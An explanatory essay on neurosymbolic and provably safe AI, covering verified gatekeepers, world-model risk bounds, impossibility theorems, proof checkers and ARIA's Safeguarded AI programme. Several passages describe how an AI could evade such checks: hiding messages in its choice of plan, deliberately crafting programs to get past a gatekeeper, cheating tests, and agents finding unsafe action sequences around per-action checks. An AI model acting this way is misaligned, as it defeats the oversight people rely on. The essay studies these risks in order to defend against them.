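*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* compares systems by their reasoning, assurances, interfacing (how well people and the system can exchange information) and learning. It ranks assurances as weakest for networks that designers train without stated requirements and then have to test from outside. Networks penalized during training for violating requirements rank in the middle, as do networks with an extra layer that gives forbidden outputs zero probability. Networks whose structure makes a violation impossible have the strongest assurances. Designers can also try to verify a property after training.

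A car could have a strong assurance that it obeys a traffic rule and still confuse pedestrians with red lights, because the rule applies to the network's own symbols, which may be wrong. Some assurances about physics avoid this problem. For example, designers can ensure that when a molecule is rotated, the forces a network predicts between its atoms always rotate with it. The network doesn't have to recognise the atoms, because their positions are already numbers in the input.

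The RAIL paper names several barriers to stronger assurances. Checking takes more resources as systems grow, small errors in format can break the link between a network and a program, and an early mistake can spread through later steps. The paper's scales are also only descriptive so far, and it calls for definitions and measurements that engineers could use.

### A robot with a screwdriver

In *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) propose robots whose plans people can audit and machines can check against safety rules. In their example, a robot has to put a screw into an aluminium part. A vision model identifies the screw's thread as M3, with a confidence of 0.70. The factory's design files list the hole's thread, also M3, and the part's material. The planner confirms that the screw fits, looks up a torque limit of 0.6 newton-metres and produces five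 steps: pick, align, insert, tighten and verify.

The torque limit comes from the design files, so a camera error cannot change it, but the check that the screw fits does depend on the camera. If the camera gets the screw's size wrong, the plan can pass every check and still fail. The researchers' defences are to let the planner reject low-confidence facts and to stop tightening if the torque rises too quickly. They state that a plan's guarantees hold only relative to the planner's abstract model and its assumptions. The design is sensible, but they illustrate it with one imagined case and report no experiments, so they have not shown that it would be safe in a factory.

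Zheng and colleagues propose a contract that specifies the conditions for relying on a network, with the network outputting "unknown" when those conditions fail. This could help in fog or when a sensor breaks. It would not catch the ambulance's mistake, because a network that has swapped two concepts can be confidently wrong even in clear weather.

### Measured gains

Hybrid systems have improved performance in some engineering work. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes a system from the company MSBAI in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each important one against hard limits, and a trusted physics program confirms the result. One of its tasks is to set up simulations of airflow around aircraft. On shapes new to the system, the share of simulations that converged on a solution rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 attempts. The symbolic layer accounted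 for 13 percentage points on a measure of how well the simulations captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface.

These results come from a company testing its own product, and they concern the quality of simulations. They don't show that engineers understood the system better or that it prevented accidents. The wider literature has the same gap, because it includes few experiments with people. About 45% of the studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed concerned hybrid systems. These systems reportedly learned from fewer examples and produced traceable reasoning, but the studies evaluated them in very different ways.

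### What counts as neurosymbolic

Sceptics think that general models with tools have overtaken purpose-built hybrids. Galván-López and colleagues were still testing theirs on digits, small Sudoku boards and simple coloured shapes in September 2026, whereas a language model with a code interpreter can attempt almost any task described to it. This would follow from Sutton's argument that general methods overtake built-in knowledge. Even the RAIL paper concedes that companies can deploy products without formal neurosymbolic methods, by surrounding their networks with ordinary code that enforces the companies' requirements.

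Supporters reply that a language model with tools is a neurosymbolic system. The RAIL paper counts any program that a language model calls as a symbolic component, along with the ordinary code that companies write around their networks. It also counts AlphaGo, the Go program that combined neural networks with a search through legal moves, as neurosymbolic. On this definition, neurosymbolic AI has already succeeded, mostly in systems built by people who did not use the name.

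The supporters are right that these systems rely on explicit rules and programs, but the definition is so broad that a system can meet it and remain almost entirely opaque. AlphaGo never made an illegal move, yet it could not explain why a move was promising. Even when a solver's answers follow perfectly from the problems it receives, the language model may give it the wrong problem, misread its answer or not call it at all. The RAIL paper accepts that these systems' reliability depends on such choices and that the choices often go wrong.

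For safety, it matters more which component decides whether an action goes ahead. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a language model with tools usually keeps that control and often checks its own work. They want "a check that can refuse an action", built separately from the model that proposed it. Even with the same language model and solver, people can prove very little about what a system will do if the model can bypass the solver. If every action must pass the solver's check, they can prove that the system never takes a forbidden action, provided that the facts the solver relies on are true. That assumption is reasonable for a torque limit from a design file, but much less so for a pedestrian whom only a network has identified.

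## Whether opaque AI can be made safe by proof

A separate check that can block an AI's actions is most useful when people can prove which actions it will allow. Researchers who want to rely on such proofs disagree about whether people must also be able to understand how the AI itself works.

In *Safe AI*, a set of lecture slides, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that black-box AI is unlikely to offer the assurance and transparency people need. He proposes "well-founded AI", built from components with defined meanings so that designers could work out the properties of the whole from its parts. It would rely on verified software, and hardware would run only programs with a certificate.

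His slides include a small model for catching people who open many fake accounts. It assumes that there are typically about 1,000 people, of whom about 95% are honest and have one login each, while a dishonest person typically has about 100. If two logins with the same owner do business, one recommends the other 99% of the time. A reader can dispute any of these numbers, as with the burglar-alarm network. But in both models somebody has to name the variables, and nobody knows how to do that for a photograph.

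In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that an AI can remain opaque as long as it supplies a proof with whatever it produces. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. In this scheme, a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI to reject any command that lacks a valid proof. They argue that the check works whatever the AI's aims are, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood.

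They expect that most of the programs people finally rely on will not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Networks would discover methods, write the code and find the proofs. People, with AI's help, would decide what the code has to do.

### A bound on the risk of a flood

Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the 17 authors of a more general framework. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components:

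- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI, or its output, meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a bound on risk:

probability of harm, according to the world model ≤ p

Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank holds 100 units and now contains 70. The specification requires the chance of an overflow in the next three hours to be at most 1 in 100,000. The world model consists of two assumptions. The town draws between 5 and 15 units an hour, and each hour the outlet valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of jamming, in which case the town draws nothing.

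The network proposes pumping 12 units an hour. The model includes no probabilities for the town's demand, so the verifier assumes the worst case, 5 units an hour. Without a jam, the tank gains 7 units an hour and reaches 91. Each jammed hour adds another 5, so an overflow takes two jammed hours. The chance of that is about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million, and the verifier accepts the plan. It would reject a plan to pump 15 units an hour, because the tank could reach 100 without a jam, and a single jammed hour would make it overflow.

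Neither calculation uses the network's weights, so it doesn't matter that nobody can read them. But by squaring 0.001, the verifier treats a jam in one hour as unrelated to a jam in the next. A real valve probably stays jammed until somebody mends it, which changes the results:

| Units pumped each hour | Highest chance of overflow if each jam lasts an hour | Highest chance if the valve stays jammed |
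|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 0.0003% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier accepted a plan whose true risk is more than 600 times the proved bound, although the proof contains no mistake. The plan to pump 10 units is safe under both models, because the tank would only just fill even if the town drew nothing for three hours. But it leaves the town a lower reserve, which could fall to 55 units if demand is high. Even this plan fails if the gauge reads 70 when the tank holds 80.

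Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000 per hour, this lower bound is 99.97% for three hours but 42% for a year. Someone also has to choose ε, and an engineer who hasn't considered that a valve might stay jammed has no reason to make ε large.

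They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that people can at least inspect the assumptions in a world model. The bridge comparison is a better argument for using good models and generous margins, like the plan to pump 10 units, than for demanding a proof.

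### A Mars lander and a virus

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong proofs will not be available soon for the threats that worry people most. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of a bug in its design. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. By one estimate he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave most of the risk.

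Dickson thinks biology is much harder. He argues that to prove a DNA synthesiser cannot make a dangerous virus, people would need to simulate what the virus does to a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He also asks how a buyer could tell that the machine on the laboratory bench is the one the proof describes.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 framework, answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. Her main point is that a model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. For example, the proof that pumping 10 units is safe doesn't depend on how much water the town uses. For a virus, she proposes comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect a person.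 The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it avoids simulating a whole body. It would still miss DNA that causes harm in other ways, such as by coding for a toxin.

Omohundro made a simpler suggestion in the comments on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would make only those. People could probably prove that a machine obeys such a list, because the proof would involve no biology. The board would have to do all the biological work of deciding which sequences to permit, and a laboratory that invents new sequences every day might find the approval process slow.

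Ammann also recommends a monitor and a simple backup system. In the water tank example, the level should be at most 77 after an hour of pumping 12 units. If the valve jammed, the monitor would measure 82 and could switch off the pump long before a flood, even though the world model was wrong about jams. One commenter objected that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee, and called the whole programme "vaporware". This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but an engineer has good reason to want both the proof and the monitor.

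The two sides are closer on where the method applies. Ammann considers it unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify what is safe. She expects it to work best in areas that are scientifically well understood, such as power grids and supply chains. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks anyone who builds only such tools will lose out to people who build generally capable AI.

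Another commenter asked how anyone could write a conservative model of human psychology. The question matters because Ammann is considering AI systems that may be able to manipulate the people who talk to them. Part of her answer is to accept only a solution that is provably correct and provably the only correct one. The AI can then give that answer or decline, but it cannot hide a message in its choice of answer.

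In the water tank example, a network that orders a whole number of units from 0 to 10 in each of three hours can choose from 1,331 safe plans, enough to hide a ten-bit message in each plan. If the specification instead requires the largest equal hourly amount that can never cause an overflow, the only answer is 10, which leaves no room for a hidden message. But few useful tasks have a single correct answer, so requiring one would rule out a lot of work that people want AI to do.

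### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In 2026 several researchers published theorems about the limits of verification. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action, which he calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper needs evidence that a machine can check before it approves anything. He proves that no gatekeeper can approve all the safe programs without also approving an unsafe one:

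1. Take any computation, and write a program that runs it and opens the safe if it ever finishes.
2. This program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes.
3. A perfect gatekeeper could therefore identify every computation that never finishes.
4. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can do this.

One such program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. To approve it, the gatekeeper would need a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven.

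The theorem doesn't rule out a gatekeeper that rejects every unsafe program and some safe ones. Linux, for example, has a verifier for small extensions to the core of the operating system. It accepts those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless. A programmer whose extension is rejected can simplify it. The theorem also doesn't prevent people from designing for verification, because they need a proof only for the program they choose to build, not a method that works for all programs. The drug dispenser's designers, for instance, needed a proof about only five clauses.

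A developer who has already trained a large network has fewer options. If the verifier cannot determine whether the network is safe, the developer can train another one or decide not to use it, but cannot simply rewrite it more clearly.

Pérez-Acle also shows that a time limit helps less than one might hope. If programs may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can check each one by running it for T steps, but no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster on every program. A program could run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts, so any verdict that leaves the program time to act within its T steps is wrong.

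Programs this awkward rarely arise by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and a 128-step test caught every unsafe one among those he could classify. But an AI trying to get past the gatekeeper could write an awkward program on purpose. That is a good reason to require a proof instead of relying on tests, since the gatekeeper can refuse any program without one.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) covers finite machines as well as unlimited ones. Its main theorem is that no general procedure for certifying highly expressive AI can be infallible, complete (able to certify every safe system) and practical to run. A computer could in principle always determine whether a fixed finite machine is safe, but in the worst case the calculation would take far too long. Designers can again avoid this limit by giving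 up completeness.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, draws a broader conclusion than his theorem supports. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that in any proof system, once n is large enough, nobody can prove a statement of the form "x obeys the policy, and its complexity is above n". He concludes that no verifier can certify all the complex cases that obey a policy.

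That conclusion doesn't follow. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that proof systems cannot establish high complexity, so Hasan's combined statement is unprovable even if someone can prove the part about the policy. A verifier only has to prove that part. Suppose the policy is that the pump never delivers more than 10 units an hour. A year of random orders from 0 to 10 has no description much shorter than the orders, but a checker can confirm that they obey the policy by reading the list.

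Panigrahy and Sharan prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that, under strict definitions, a system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it always matches or exceeds human ability. A gatekeeper doesn't need human-level reasoning, because it only has to check the proofs it receives and may refuse any it cannot follow.

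None of these theorems concerns the errors that flooded the tank or released amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy. Even if a designer avoids programs that verifiers cannot check, the system can still have a false world model or a missing clause.

### An untrusted author and a small checker

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is routine if it spells out every step. The five-line table that justified Rosa's penicillin was a proof of this kind. A checker would only have to confirm that each line came from the chart or followed from earlier lines by one of the clauses. The check would be the same whether a pharmacist or a hostile language model had written the table.

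Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. People therefore need to understand the checker and the statement it has checked, but not the proof or the AI that found it. Using a proof checker also makes training more reliable. Dalrymple points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

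VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the difficulty of calculations, was open from the late 1970s until November 2026. That month Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it, both with versions for the proof checker Lean, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. The proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, the additions and multiplications needed to compute a permanent grow in number faster than any fixed power of the table's size, which is not true of determinants. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

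Mathematicians can accept the result without understanding how the models found these proofs. But they have to read the statement in Lean and the definitions behind it, because an error there would mean the models had proved a different theorem. In this case the definitions are short, and experts have used them for decades.

Software specifications are harder to get right. Suppose a hospital asks a language model for a program that sorts its waiting list, with a proof that the output is in order of urgency. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The hospital can also require the output to contain exactly the same patients as the input, which rules out that program. But a program that also emails the list to a stranger could still meet both requirements, because they cover only the list it returns.

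The proof gives the hospital reason to trust the sorting, but it doesn't make the model transparent. It doesn't show why the model wrote the program as it did or what the model will write next week. A model with a harmful aim could still pursue it through anything the specification left out. To guard against that, the hospital would need to read the program, restrict what the program can do, or write a better specification.

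### From gatekeepers to tools

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded these ideas through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's first author. The programme aimed to show that leading AI models could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

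Part of the money was for a team that would develop specialised AI to use the programme's tools. In a November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said he had dropped this plan because general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately, and they did.

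In May 2026 Ammann, the programme's director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into open-source tools for modelling and proof that many AI agents could use at the same time. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

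Moving the £18 million suggests confidence that opaque models can write proofs. The judgement about gatekeepers is more discouraging for Tegmark and Omohundro, whose plan depends on global standards for AI hardware. A gatekeeper offers little protection if developers can run the same model without one.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send messages that once travelled on private wires. HACMS, an earlier American programme, had shown that verified software can be secure when its components withstood long attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. A firewall is a good choice because its world model consists largely of other software and its specification concerns messages rather than harm.

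Verified software has been rare because people had to write the proofs, and the work grew quickly with the size of the system. Meanwhile, AI has made unverified software very easy to produce. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its success will depend on whether AI can make proofs easy enough to produce for verification to keep up.

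In her plan, she accepts part of Dickson's criticism. She lists as an open problem how an outsider could be sure that a proof is about the system in front of them. She also predicts that as proofs become easier, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check very carefully.

### A correct formula for the wrong rule

Language models can also translate people's requirements into logic, but a proof checker cannot check whether the translation is right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in AI agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues observe that such translations are usually well formed, so a planner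 or verifier would accept many of the wrong ones.

An invented example shows how this happens. A company tells its agent never to send a customer's file without asking first. Here are three translations, all of them valid in a suitable logic, and what a verifier would do with each:

| Plan | A plan that sends a file must also ask | No sending until the agent has asked | No sending a file until the agent has asked about that file |
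|---|---|---|---|
| Send file A, then ask about A | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Ask about A, send A, send B | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Ask about A, send A | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The last translation would also allow a plan in which the agent asks about file A, the customer refuses, and the agent sends the file anyway, a flaw that is easy to overlook. The company never mentioned the customer's answer because any employee would have understood that it mattered.

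The benchmark figures may be out of date, since the review includes studies from as far back as 2022 and models have improved greatly. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow area.

One less certain finding comes from a study of agents that carried out transactions for customers, with a safety check on each action. The check blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to act. Translating rules more accurately would not solve this by itself, since a rule about single actions can match exactly what somebody wrote and still allow a harmful sequence of actions.

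AI may help people find mistakes in specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different answers. For example, the last two translations in the table give different answers for the plan that asks about file A and then sends B. A customer could say that the agent should not send B without reading any logic. The plan in which the customer refuses is harder to find by comparing translations, because all three accept it.
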